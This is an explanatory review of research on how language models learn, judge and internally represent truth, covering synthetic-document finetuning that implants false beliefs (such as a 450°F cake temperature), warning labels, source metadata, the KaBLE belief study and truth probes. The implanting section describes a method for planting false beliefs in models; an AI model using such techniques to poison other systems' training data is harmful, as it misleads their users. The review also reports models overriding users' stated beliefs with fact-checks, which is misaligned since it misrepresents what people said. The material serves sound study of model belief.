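Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained models on claims that mostly contradicted what the models had already learned, a conflict that FictionalQA avoided. They then measured each claim's "belief depth", which they define by the model's behaviour and by how closely the claim resembles known facts inside the model. This definition leaves aside the philosophical question of whether a model believes anything.

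One of the false claims was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is about 350°F. The researchers first described a world in which the claim was true, with supporting details and consequences. A language model used this description to plan many types of document, such as textbooks and news reports, then drafted and revised 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and finetuned Llama 3.3 70B, an already post-trained assistant, on the mixture. They did this for 24 claims at four levels of plausibility.

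| Kind of claim | Example | Could a specially trained probe tell it from true statements? |
|---|---|---|
| Absurd | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |
| Subtly wrong | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Yes |
| Plausible event, before the model's training data ended | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | In 2 of 5 cases |
| Plausible event, after that date | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No |

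The first tests measured whether models applied the implanted facts in tasks that didn't mention them. The cake model had to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety in commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Models usually did apply the facts, though less reliably when the facts were absurd. The gravity claim even affected one model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

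Slocum and colleagues told the models that they had just been trained on something false, and asked them to answer from common sense. This only slightly reduced the models' acceptance of the false claims. When another model pointed out contradictions in a four-turn debate, the trained models often argued back with details from their documents. Belief in absurd claims was less robust. The model trained on a false inverse cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a passage that asserted it.

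Reasoning did not help much either, because the model now recalled the false claim as fact. Given more time to reason, Qwen3-32B sometimes noted that 350°F was common advice and then settled on 450°F. It switched between the true and false claims while reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases. Larger models accepted the false claims at least as readily as smaller ones.

In the third set of tests, the researchers looked inside the model. A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements classed most implanted claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false, except among the absurd claims. In a stricter test on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers trained a probe specifically to find implanted falsehoods, and it found the less plausible ones (see table). This does not prove that the model disbelieved them, because the probe may have detected the style of the documents,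 which used words of surprise far more often than normal web pages do.

The results for events after the training data ended are weaker evidence than they look. The original model already tended to agree with the implanted claims, because the researchers had often chosen surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, and implanted the claim that they had not happened. The results for cakes and concrete are better evidence that training can replace one answer with another. Putting the false story in a prompt had a less lasting effect. The model used the story in related tasks but tended to abandon it when challenged.

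Stating the claim directly and consistently across documents mattered most, but variety also helped. A model trained on paraphrases of a single description could repeat the claim when asked, but it applied the claim to new problems much better when trained on many kinds of document. Similarly, Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that models memorised structured lists of invented facts almost perfectly, but that training on varied articles helped them more in answering questions.

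### Documents marked as false

A warning at the top of each document did not stop models from learning its false claims, as it should have if they learned from text the way a careful reader does. Slocum and colleagues added a notice that the document was synthetic and that someone had "inserted [it] into LLM training data to make them believe something false". A longer version also identified the untrue parts. Another warning labelled the text a "fake document from Makebelievistan".

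The warnings reduced acceptance of the absurd claims but had little or no effect on acceptance of the more plausible ones. Yet when a model was asked whether the documents were trustworthy, it easily spotted the warning and identified them as false. So a model can judge a text correctly and still learn its claims as fact.

The training penalty may explain why. After the warning, the model still has to predict the sentence about baking cakes at 450°F. It can learn to write "450" only after such a warning, or whenever cakes come up. Both reduce the penalty equally, and nothing in the new text penalises the second habit, because no other document mentions 350. The model may confine an absurd claim to the labelled documents because the claim conflicts with so much else it has learned that this is the easier change. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment did not test it.

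Telling the model to pretend worked better. The researchers trained it on conversations that began with a hidden instruction, in which they described the false story, labelled it false and told the model to act as if it were true. When they later removed the instruction, the model no longer accepted the claim, however plausible it was. Putting a similar instruction at the top of documents helped but did not fully stop the model from accepting the claim. Conversations with only a warning did no better than documents with a warning.

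Slocum and colleagues suggest that the instruction led the model to learn the claim as part of a role, separate from its usual truthful character. This is close to Shanahan's view of a chatbot as a player of roles, and to Searle's account of fiction as pretended assertion. A simpler explanation is that the model could have produced the right replies by reading the instruction, which contained the whole false story, without needing to store the claim. The long warning also summarised the story but failed, which counts against this explanation. But that warning appeared in documents, not conversations, so the two cases aren't directly comparable.

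A novel is in some ways more like the warning than the instruction to pretend. Its cover or first page may call it fiction, but nothing tells the model to play along. Models probably don't mistake Sherlock Holmes for a real detective because so many other texts describe him as a character. No such texts correct a plausible detail about Victorian plumbing invented for an otherwise accurate historical novel, so a model may well learn it as fact.

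### Whether models trust reliable sources

A warning might work better if the model had learned that text with such warnings tends to be wrong. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested this idea with meaningless labels in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They gave famous people random aliases and finetuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on definitions such as "xyz is Cleopatra" and on questions and answers about the aliases. Each definition began with one of two random strings, which served as the name of its source. Definitions from the first source always agreed with the answers, and those from the second never did. For example, if the first source defined xyz as Cleopatra, the answers described xyz as a queen.

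The researchers then trained the model on new definitions from both sources, without questions. When they asked about the new aliases, the model relied more on definitions from the source that had been right before. The labels had no inherent meaning, so the model must have learned their reliability in the first stage of training. When a source was right 95 per cent of the time, the model relied more on some of its wrong definitions than on correct ones from the unreliable source.

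The effect was small and appeared only in models with at least about a billion parameters. When the researchers asked directly who an alias stood for, the model answered more accurately if the definition came from a third source it had not seen before than if it came from the reliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this result. Perhaps the model had learned to discount the unreliable source more than to favour the reliable one.

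Slocum and colleagues looked for a similar effect in their own documents and found little. It made no difference whether they attributed the false claims to well-known people and institutions, to believable invented ones, or to nobody in particular. Replacing technical language with everyday wording reduced acceptance on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic.

The two findings are compatible. Pythia was trained repeatedly on text from both sources, along with answers that showed which source was wrong. The documents about cakes had no such answers to contradict them. A famous university's name may also be a poor guide to accuracy on the web, because people who make things up often cite universities too. A model can probably learn to discount a source only if the rest of its training text exposes that source's mistakes.

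### Labelling sources in pretraining

Pretraining text usually isn't labelled with its source. A model may be trained on both the fact that Tim Cook is the chief executive of Apple and the joke "Tim doesn't cook anymore", with no sign that one comes from a biography and the other from a meme. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the name of the source website before each document for the first 90 per cent of pretraining. They left it out for the rest so that the model would also work without it.

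A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained with source labels on 160 billion tokens, matched the average score of one trained normally on 240 billion. Its score on TruthfulQA rose from 35.2 to 38.5 per cent. This is weak evidence that source labels make a model more truthful, because the researchers ran each experiment only once and normal training on more data reached 37.8 per cent.

When Gao and colleagues replaced each website's name with a random string, the average score was the same, so the model had not needed to know which websites were reputable. The labels seem to help by showing which documents belong together. A model trained with the real names did learn something about how writing differs between sites, however, and putting a site's address in the prompt could change its answers. On a test of common sense, putting a trivia site's address before the question raised the score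 from 54.7 to 60.9 per cent, while the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts, lowered it to 53.6.

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, found a narrower benefit. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model learned faster with full web addresses, but scored higher only when the test prompt included worked examples. Its average score rose from 46.7 to 47.8 per cent with five examples and barely changed with none. They could not reproduce the gains of Gao and colleagues, perhaps because they used different data and tests. Labels for quality, or for topic and format, did not speed up learning. The format label, the closest of these to a "fiction" label, was still useful for steering what the model wrote afterwards.

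### From finetuning to pretraining

Most experiments with invented claims used finetuning, which probably makes a claim easier to implant than pretraining does. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on thousands of documents about one claim and none that disagreed. They did this after post-training, so no later stage could correct the result. Such concentrated training can also make a model bring up the subject where it isn't relevant. In an early version of the experiment, a model trained on a false account of the approval of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, mentioned the drug when asked about careers in healthcare policy. Mixing in ordinary web pages and putting a short tag before each synthetic document made this less common but did not eliminate it.

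The finding that models absorb plausible false statements when nothing contradicts them should carry over to pretraining. Pretraining uses the same penalty, and GPT-3 picked up its superstitions there without researchers planting them. It is less certain that warnings would also fail in pretraining. Pretraining data contains many kinds of warning and a great deal of text that shows whether they were deserved, so a model could learn what they mean. Krasheninnikov and colleagues did find their effect in a tiny model trained from scratch, but the effect was weak, and the "facts" were numbers between 0 and 99.

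The studies that used realistic pretraining (Roland and So, Gao and colleagues, and Fan and colleagues) did not test whether the models accepted planted false claims. A direct test would pretrain several copies of a model on the same collection of text and add the same invented claim to each, presented as news for one copy, as part of a novel for another and under a warning for a third. Each copy would then need the same post-training before being asked about the claim.

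## Judging a statement compared with producing one

Language models often judge statements more accurately than they write them. In the snowballing experiments of Zhang, Press and colleagues, for example, GPT-4 usually called its own false sentences false when asked about them. The size of the gap depends heavily on how researchers measure each ability, and models sometimes write more accurately than they judge.

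### Poor writers as fact-checkers

In *Language Models Hallucinate, but May Excel at Fact Verification*, Guan, Dodge and colleagues (2023) tested early models on both producing and judging statements. The models completed sentences given the first two tokens and wrote five-sentence paragraphs about subjects from Wikipedia, and human annotators checked every sentence. The models also judged whether short claims from the FEVER dataset, about half of them true, were factual. In some runs the prompt also contained ten passages retrieved from Wikipedia.

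| Model | True sentences when completing a sentence | True sentences when writing a paragraph | Claims judged correctly without passages | Claims judged correctly with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5 (11 billion parameters) | 33% | 10% | 74% | 94% |
| GPT-3.5 | 90% | 37% | 74% | 92% |

FLAN-T5 wrote the worst paragraphs of the four models in the study, and none of its 25 was entirely true. When given retrieved passages, it was the best overall at judging whether statements were true, ahead of both GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT.

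The jump from 10 to 94 per cent exaggerates the gap between judging a statement and producing one. Only the judge could consult Wikipedia. The paragraphs were also about much more obscure subjects than the sentence openings, which were about 335 times as common in a large collection of web text. And a judge that answered "true" every time would have scored 52 per cent, while a writer that picked facts at random would almost never be right.

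A fairer comparison is between completing a sentence and judging a statement without being given passages. FLAN-T5 still did better at judging, by 74 per cent to 33. GPT-3.5 did better at completing, by 90 per cent to 74, probably because a model can choose a safe claim when it writes but has to judge whatever claim it is given.

FLAN-T5 also relied heavily on the passages in its prompt. When Guan and colleagues replaced them with a single invented sentence that contradicted each true claim or supported each false one, FLAN-T5's accuracy fell to 9 per cent and ChatGPT's to 24 per cent. Much of the models' apparent ability to recognise truth was therefore an ability to check one text against another, which is very useful if the second text is reliable.

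Political fact-checking seems to depend on evidence in the same way. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* scored models by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives every verdict category equal weight. The best set-up scored 0.90 when the prompt included summaries of articles by the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, and 0.27 without them. Reasoning and web search did not close the gap. But a summary of a fact-check may nearly state the verdict, so the higher score partly measures reading comprehension.

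### The KaBLE study

The best-known recent study of how models judge statements is *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, which Mirac Suzgun, James Zou and colleagues published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. The experiments tested something narrower than whether chatbots confuse fact and fiction. Their results are in some ways evidence against the idea that chatbots do, though many readers took the study as proof of it.

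The researchers built a benchmark called KaBLE, short for Knowledge and Belief Evaluation. It puts 1,000 statements, half true and half false, into 13 question templates, which makes 13,000 questions. They tested 24 models, including GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each question offers three answers: yes, no and undeterminable. The project's leaderboard, *Belief in the Machine*, lists the answers that count as correct. Here is how five of the templates would treat the myth that people use only 10 per cent of their brains:

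| Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Is it true that people use only 10 per cent of their brains? | No, or undeterminable |
| I believe that people use only 10 per cent of their brains. Is it true that they do? | No, or undeterminable |
| I believe that people use only 10 per cent of their brains. Do I believe that they do? | Yes |
| Mary believes that people use only 10 per cent of their brains. Does Mary believe that they do? | Yes |
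| James believes that people use only 10 per cent of their brains. Mary does not. Does James believe that they do? | Yes |

The first two questions are about brains. The other three are about people, and the answer is "yes" whether or not the statement is true.

The models did well on the questions about the world. According to the Nature Asia press release *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), the newer models (GPT-4o and later) correctly verified 91.1 per cent of true statements and 91.5 per cent of false ones. Older models managed 84.8 and 71.5 per cent. The marking was a little generous with false statements, because "undeterminable" counted as correct. But only "yes" counted for true statements, so a model that answered "undeterminable" to everything would have failed on those. The newer models must therefore have been distinguishing true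 statements from false ones.

News coverage focused on the third question, which tested whether a model would acknowledge that the user held a belief. GPT-4o did so 98.2 per cent of the time when the belief was true and 64.4 per cent when it was false. DeepSeek R1 did so over 90 per cent of the time for true beliefs and 14.4 per cent for false ones. On average, the newer models were 34.3 per cent less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one.

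Models commonly failed by correcting the user. In Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), Zou imagines telling ChatGPT that he believes people use only 10 per cent of their brains, then asking what fraction he believes they use. The model asks for clarification and explains that the idea is a myth, instead of repeating his figure. This answers the question poorly, but the model could not have given that answer without information that the claim is false.

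The question and its correct answer have the same form whether the statement is true or false, so a model that could not tell true statements from false ones would score about the same on both. DeepSeek R1's drop of more than 75 percentage points is good evidence that it was responding to whether the statements were true.

The newer models also had little trouble with the idea that somebody can believe a falsehood. When the believer was Mary or James, their accuracy fell by only 1.6 per cent for false beliefs, compared with 15.5 per cent for older models. They had trouble mainly when the believer was the user.

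One reason may be that "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?" is a strange question. People seldom need a machine to tell them what they have just said, so a model trained on human conversation may well take the question as a request to check the claim, as a friend might. The three fixed answers also don't allow the most helpful reply, which would acknowledge the belief and add that it is mistaken.

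The failure still matters in practice because, as Zou points out, part of helping someone is understanding what they believe. A therapist's assistant that replaced a patient's stated belief with the correct fact would give the therapist a false record of what the patient thinks.

### How the finding changed in the retelling

The models corrected false beliefs too readily, but some news reports said the opposite. Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion* said that all the models had "systematically failed to correct the false belief". NDTV's *Stanford Study Claims AI Chatbots Struggle To Distinguish Between Beliefs And Facts* reported that chatbots failed to identify when a belief was false, and that this made them more likely to hallucinate. The verification scores of about 91 per cent contradict NDTV's first claim, and the belief questions did not measure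 hallucination.

The misreading affects the remedies people propose. An expert quoted by The Independent suggested training models to be more cautious, which might reduce hallucination but make the models somewhat less useful. More caution could easily worsen answers to the question about the user's own belief, because a cautious model might answer "undeterminable" when the right answer is "yes".

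The paper's abstract contributes to this confusion by opening with the need to tell belief from knowledge and "fact from fiction". None of the 13 tasks involves fiction in the ordinary sense, such as a passage from a novel or a question about whether Sherlock Holmes was a real detective. The false statements in KaBLE are about the real world, and the study doesn't test how models treat statements about invented worlds.

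### Tests on newer models

In August 2026 Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, repeated the question about the user's own belief with ten open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download. Four of them belong to the Qwen 3.5 family, released in 2026. The results varied enormously:

| Model | True beliefs acknowledged | False beliefs acknowledged | False beliefs acknowledged when told not to fact-check |
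|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99% | 85% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 92% | 35% | 87% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 94% | 33% | 96% |

Newer models were not reliably better. Gemma 3, from 2025, had almost no difficulty, while two of the Qwen models from 2026 failed on about two thirds of the false beliefs.

The last column comes from adding a reminder that "your job is not fact checking" and that the question concerned the user's stated belief. Across four ways of stating a belief, such as "I think" and "I suppose", this reminder raised the ten models' average accuracy on false claims from 48.3 to 80.7 per cent. An instruction to check the facts lowered it to 37.2 per cent. All the instructions mentioned the user's stated belief, so perhaps some of the gain came from making the question clearer. But an instruction that permitted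 fact-checking raised accuracy only to 56.8 per cent, which suggests that most of the gain came from forbidding it.

Nguyen and Salim use the term "task confusion" for cases where the model answers whether the claim is true when the user asked something else. The confusion often shows in the model's written reasoning. When a user supposed that Pope Urban III called the First Crusade to free the Holy Land from Buddhist rule, Gemma 3 12B correctly replied that the pope was Urban II and the rulers were Muslim, but on that basis gave the wrong answer, "no".

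A language model acting as a grader classed 43 per cent of 9,000 sampled responses as mainly checking the facts. When the claim was false, those responses were right 25 per cent of the time, while the others were right 76 per cent of the time.

The gap between true and false claims also depended on wording. It averaged 28 percentage points for "I believe", 50 for "I vaguely remember" and −14 for "I seriously doubt". The negative gap means the models were better at acknowledging doubts about false claims than doubts about true ones. This would be expected if the models tend to affirm users who are right, since a user who doubts a false claim is right.

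These experiments did not include the leading closed models, such as those of OpenAI and Anthropic, so it isn't clear how today's best assistants would do. A related experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives some reason for optimism. Models had to predict where a character with a false belief about an object's location would look for it. GPT-5 gave almost all its probability to the place where the character believed the object was. GPT-4o gave that place only 43 per cent in one condition and about 77 per cent in others. Human adults' own knowledge biased them towards the true location, but GPT-5 did not show this bias. However, the experiment tested questions about a third person's beliefs, which the newer models in KaBLE already handled well.

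### Comparing "true" with "false"

Researchers can also get a judgement from a model without asking for one, by using the probability it assigns to a statement. That probability alone is not enough, because familiar falsehoods are often more probable than obscure truths. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, therefore test whether the same statement is more probable after "The following statement is factually true:" or after "The following statement is factually false:".

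Call the two probabilities q₁ and q₀. If the statement has L tokens, the evidence that it is true is

E = (log q₁ − log q₀) / L

Srey and colleagues average E over five differently worded pairs of introductions. They then turn it into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−E − a))

Here a allows for how common true statements are in the collection. It is 0 if half of them are true.

Take "Jane Austen was born in Steventon", which is true, and "Jane Austen was born in London", which is false. Suppose that each word is one token, that the first five words are equally probable after either introduction, and that the last word has these invented probabilities:

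| Last word | After "true" | After "false" | Ratio | Score without dividing by length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steventon | 0.03 | 0.01 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| London | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

London is the more probable word after both introductions because so many sentences mention it. A method that relied on probability alone would therefore choose the false statement. Comparing each word's probability after the two introductions cancels out London's frequency and favours Steventon. Dividing by length pulls both scores towards 0.5, but it stops long statements from getting extreme scores just because they have more tokens.

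Srey and colleagues tested the method on 48,680 true and false statements in eight languages, about subjects such as cities, animals and chemical elements. They used 12 model sizes from the Qwen and Gemma families, each before and after post-training. Their main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5. The method scored 0.778 in English and averaged 0.689 across all eight languages. Using only the introduction that called the statement true gave an average of 0.631, so the comparison improved the score.

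Asking the models whether a statement was true or false, and comparing the probabilities of the two answers, worked about as well. It scored 0.744 in English and 0.694 on average. The new method's scores were closer to real probabilities in all eight languages. They came closest in Hindi and Thai, but there they sat near 0.5 and barely separated true statements from false ones, with AUROCs of 0.581 and 0.601. If half the statements are true, a method that gives every statement a score of 0.5 is well calibrated but can't tell which ones are true.

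The tests also included no models larger than 14 billion parameters, so they are a poor guide to the largest current models. They suggest that post-training can obscure a model's judgement. The method's average score was 0.736 for base models and 0.652 for post-trained ones questioned in their usual chat format, and the drop was even larger for asking directly.

### Error rates and abstention in current models

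A published "hallucination rate" can mean several things. Suppose a model answers a share C of the questions correctly, gets a share W wrong and abstains on a share A, so that C + W + A = 1. Its errors are then

- W as a share of all questions
- W / (W + A) as a share of the questions it did not answer correctly
- W / (C + W) as a share of the questions it attempted.

The results that Kalai and colleagues discuss for SimpleQA, and those that Live in the Future reported for GPT-5.5 on Artificial Analysis's test AA-Omniscience, show how far apart these can be:

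| Model and test | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, among those not answered correctly | Wrong, among those attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, SimpleQA | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 97% | 79% |
| GPT-5-mini, SimpleQA | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 25% | 57% |
| GPT-5.5, AA-Omniscience | 57% | about 38% | about 5% | nearly 90% | about 40% |

Artificial Analysis's figure must be the second kind, so GPT-5.5 got about 38 per cent of all the questions wrong. Readers who took the published rate as the chance that an answer is false would overestimate that chance by more than a factor of two.

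In November 2026, Voss reported a rate of 4.2 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon, an unreleased Google model. If that rate is defined the same way, the model would abstain on about 96 of every 100 questions it cannot answer correctly, and at most 4.2 per cent of all its replies would be wrong. That would be a very large change from GPT-5.5, although a low rate alone doesn't show how many questions a model can answer.

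Measured accuracy also depends on whether sentences or whole paragraphs are judged. When GPT-3.5 wrote paragraphs for Guan and colleagues, 37 per cent of its sentences were true, but only 23 per cent of its paragraphs were true throughout. The choice of questions matters at least as much. Desmarais (2025), in *Which AI chatbot spews the most false information?*, reported that ten popular chatbots gave false information in one answer out of three. The significance of that figure depends on whether the questions were ordinary or built around known hoaxes. AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA are hard by design, so their error rates are probably much higher than a typical user would encounter.

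The British fact-checking charity Full Fact has begun testing chatbots on questions closer to everyday use. For its first benchmark report of 2026, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff asked several leading models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff marked the answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

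Many answers were accurate, and on some of the more sensitive questions no model repeated the central falsehood. But models repeatedly presented out-of-date figures as current, and rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied to all of it. Under the definitions of Bang and colleagues, an out-of-date answer would often be a factual error but not a hallucination, so a test for hallucination alone might miss it, even though it could lead a voter to turn up with the wrong documents.

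Chatbots did worse with claims that were still spreading. Full Fact (2026) reported in August that several models had given misinformation when asked about fake content and false claims online, including AI-generated images and stories about wars. They did so both before and after Full Fact had published articles on the claims. The truth of the statements in KaBLE was settled long ago, so a score of 91 per cent on them is a poor guide to how a chatbot will treat a new rumour.

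### Why judging can be easier

Judging a statement can take less information than writing a correct one. None of the three dates that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai's birthday was in autumn, when he was born. A model that had learned only the season could reject all three, but would have about one chance in 90 of writing the right date itself. So a model that can reject its own wrong answer could not necessarily have given the right one. This is consistent with the bound that Kalai and colleagues proved, under which good judgement does not guarantee accurate writing.

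Even an imperfect judge can be useful as a filter. About 27 per cent of the sentences in the paragraphs that Guan and colleagues collected were true. FLAN-T5, given passages from Wikipedia, accepted 72 per cent of the true sentences, and 76 per cent of the sentences it accepted were true. Publishing only the accepted sentences would nearly triple the share that are true, but it would also discard more than a quarter of the true ones. The filter would do little against a false claim that a model has learned firmly, such as the baking temperature that Slocum and colleagues implanted, because the model would tend to accept that claim too.

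Srey and colleagues tried to improve a model's writing by improving its judgement. They trained Qwen-3.5-4B to bring its scores for Hindi statements closer to its scores for the English versions, without using labels for which statements were true. Its AUROC in Hindi rose from 0.570 to 0.705. In the short Hindi biographies it wrote of 50 people, the share of claims that another language model judged correct rose from 27.5 to 32.9 per cent. A cruder form of training raised the share almost as much, but mainly by making the biographies shorter. The first method also raised the average number of correct claims per biography, from 3.2 to 3.6.

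The model's judgement improved much more than its writing. In English, the same model had an AUROC of 0.879 without this training, but only 41 per cent of the claims in its biographies were correct. The statements and the biographies covered different subjects, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but they are evidence against assuming that a model with good judgement will write accurately.

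A model's success at judging statements is evidence that something in it tracks truth. The newer models in KaBLE judged 91 per cent of both the true and the false statements correctly, which they could not have done without some information about which were which. They may have relied on shallow cues, for instance if editing had made the false statements read oddly. Their answers also don't show whether the same information is present while a model is writing a sentence, before any check on whether the sentence is true. To find that out, researchers have to examine the model's internal activity as it writes.

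## Signals of truth inside the model

Researchers can record the vectors that a language model computes at each layer while it reads or writes a sentence. People can't interpret these vectors by reading them, so researchers train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from a vector whether the sentence is true. Probes often succeed on simple statements, but it is hard to tell whether they detect truth or something that usually goes with it, such as familiarity.

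### How a probe works

Bao and colleagues start with statements they know to be true or false, on subjects such as animals, cities and inventors. They run the model on each statement and record the vector for the last token, because that vector draws on the whole sentence. Some layers separate true statements from false ones much better than others, so they choose the layer where the gap between the two groups is largest relative to the spread within each. They then fit a classifier to some of the statements and test it on the rest.

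One of the simplest classifiers takes the average vector of the true statements and subtracts the average vector of the false ones. The result is called a truth direction, written θ. To classify a new statement with vector h, the probe computes

s = θ · h − b

where θ · h means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the products, and b sets the cut-off. If s is positive, the probe classes the statement as true.

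Suppose a model's vectors had only two numbers each, with an average of (3, 2) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones. Then θ is (2, 1), and a cut-off halfway between the averages makes b 5.5. A new statement with the vector (2.5, 1) scores 5 + 1 − 5.5 = 0.5, so the probe classes it as true. One with the vector (1, 3) scores −0.5, so the probe classes it as false. The points that score 0 form a straight line perpendicular to the truth direction. The vectors of Llama 3.3 70B have 8,192 numbers, but the calculation is the same.

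Researchers usually report a probe's success as an AUROC, the measure Srey and colleagues used. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means the probe tends to rate false statements as more likely to be true than true ones.

A classifier with thousands of numbers to combine might find a pattern that has nothing to do with what the model learned. Bao and colleagues tested for this by replacing the trained weights of Llama 3.1 8B with random numbers. Classifiers for statements about animals then scored between 0.50 and 0.58. They all scored 1 with the trained weights, so the pattern came from the model's training.

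### Early findings and the problem of correlation

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a small neural network to classify statements as true or false from a model's internal activity. Collin Burns and colleagues developed a method that used contrasting pairs of statements and needed no labels. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark plotted the vectors of true and false statements and found a clear linear structure, meaning that a flat boundary could separate the two groups.

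Levinstein and Herrmann objected that a probe may detect something that merely correlates with truth. For example, a probe could tell "Riga is in Latvia" from "Riga is in Ecuador" by detecting names that often occur together. It would then misclassify "Riga is not in Latvia", which is false but contains the same two names as the true statement. When Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones, the probes failed.

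This failure depends partly on the model. Bao and colleagues' probes failed on negated statements with a small Llama model, worked on four of six topics with Llama 3.1 8B, and succeeded with a much larger model. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a low standard. But a probe that detected only whether names belong together would score well below 0.5 on negated statements, so the probes must have picked up something else as well in the larger models.

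A probe can also fail when the information it needs is still there. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models answer questions and then judge their own answers. A probe scored 0.815 at separating right answers from wrong ones when the prompt was "Is the proposed answer correct?", but only 0.650 when "correct" was changed to "incorrect".

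Jang and colleagues suspected that the vector held both the model's judgement and how the model was about to express it, and that the probe had mixed the two. They compared vectors for the same answer under different instructions and found that the differences lay mostly along a few directions, typically eight. After they removed those directions from the probe, its score on the negated question rose to 0.802. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because Levinstein and Herrmann had negated the statements themselves, whereas Jang and colleagues negated only the question about them.

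The same experiment gives some evidence about what a model represents before it is asked for a judgement. The probe scored 0.741 at the last token of the proposed answer, before the prompt asked whether the answer was correct, and 0.812 after the question. Much of the information was therefore present as soon as the answer was complete, though too late to affect its wording.

### How prediction can produce a truth signal

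Pretraining does not reward truth, so it isn't obvious why a truth direction should exist. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that it helps with prediction because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. A text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. A model that registers the first falsehood can assign more probability to the second.

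They tested the idea on small transformers trained on an artificial language. Each example contained two subjects, each followed by an attribute, as in "France's capital, Paris; Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ both attributes were correct. Otherwise, the researchers replaced both with random ones. A model that has memorised the correct pairs but ignores whether the first pair is true does not know whether to expect a correct second attribute. If there are many possible attributes, this ignorance adds an average penalty of

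H(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

which is about 0.69 when ρ is 0.5 and 0.056 when ρ is 0.99.

The smaller incentive was enough to produce a truth signal. With ρ at 0.99, a one-layer model memorised the correct pairs within 1,000 batches of training, but for a long time it still predicted the correct second attribute even when the first was false. At around 7,500 batches, a probe could suddenly separate true examples from false ones. At about the same time, the model became less confident in the memorised answer after a false first pair. No such signal appeared in this model when every example was true, presumably because it would not have improved prediction.

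Ravfogel and colleagues worked out the mechanism mathematically in an even simpler version of the model. When the model processes "France's capital, Rome", it subtracts the attribute it has stored for France (Paris) from the one in the text (Rome). If the two match, they largely cancel and leave a shorter vector. A standard step, normalisation, then rescales all vectors to the same length. After a true pair, this enlarges what is left, including the prediction for the second pair, so the model becomes more confident. After a false pair, the parts that did not cancel take up much of the fixed length and weaken the prediction.

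It is less clear that untrue claims cluster together in real text, as this explanation requires. Ravfogel and colleagues cite a collection of news articles whose annotators labelled 2.09 per cent of events as certainly false. Two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. But such labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. An article that correctly says a strike did not take place would contain a "false" event, so the figures don't show that untrue claims cluster together.

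Their test of Llama 3 8B is better evidence. The model had to complete factual sentences about the languages people speak. The probability it assigned to the correct answer was about 4.6 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. When the researchers shifted the model's vectors along the truth direction, that probability tended to rise again.

If this explanation is right, the truth signal helps a model continue true texts with true statements and false texts with false ones. In the artificial language, the "true" attribute was simply the one that usually followed a subject, so a model could in the same way come to represent a popular misconception as true. Ravfogel and colleagues present their mechanism as one possible origin of the signal, and probably not the only one.

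### Truth in fiction

A probe trained on facts may also classify statements from novels as true. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, ethical behaviour, and facts within fictional worlds, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor". In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four.

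The same probe worked on logic and on Tolkien, which is good evidence that probes don't detect only names that belong together. The probe seems to detect whether a statement is correct in its own setting. In David Lewis's terms, the model would have supplied the prefix "In *The Lord of the Rings* …" without being prompted. But the probe can't be separating fact from fiction, because it puts Frodo's journey on the same side as the boiling point of water. To avoid presenting Frodo as a historical figure, a model also needs information about which setting a statement belongs to.

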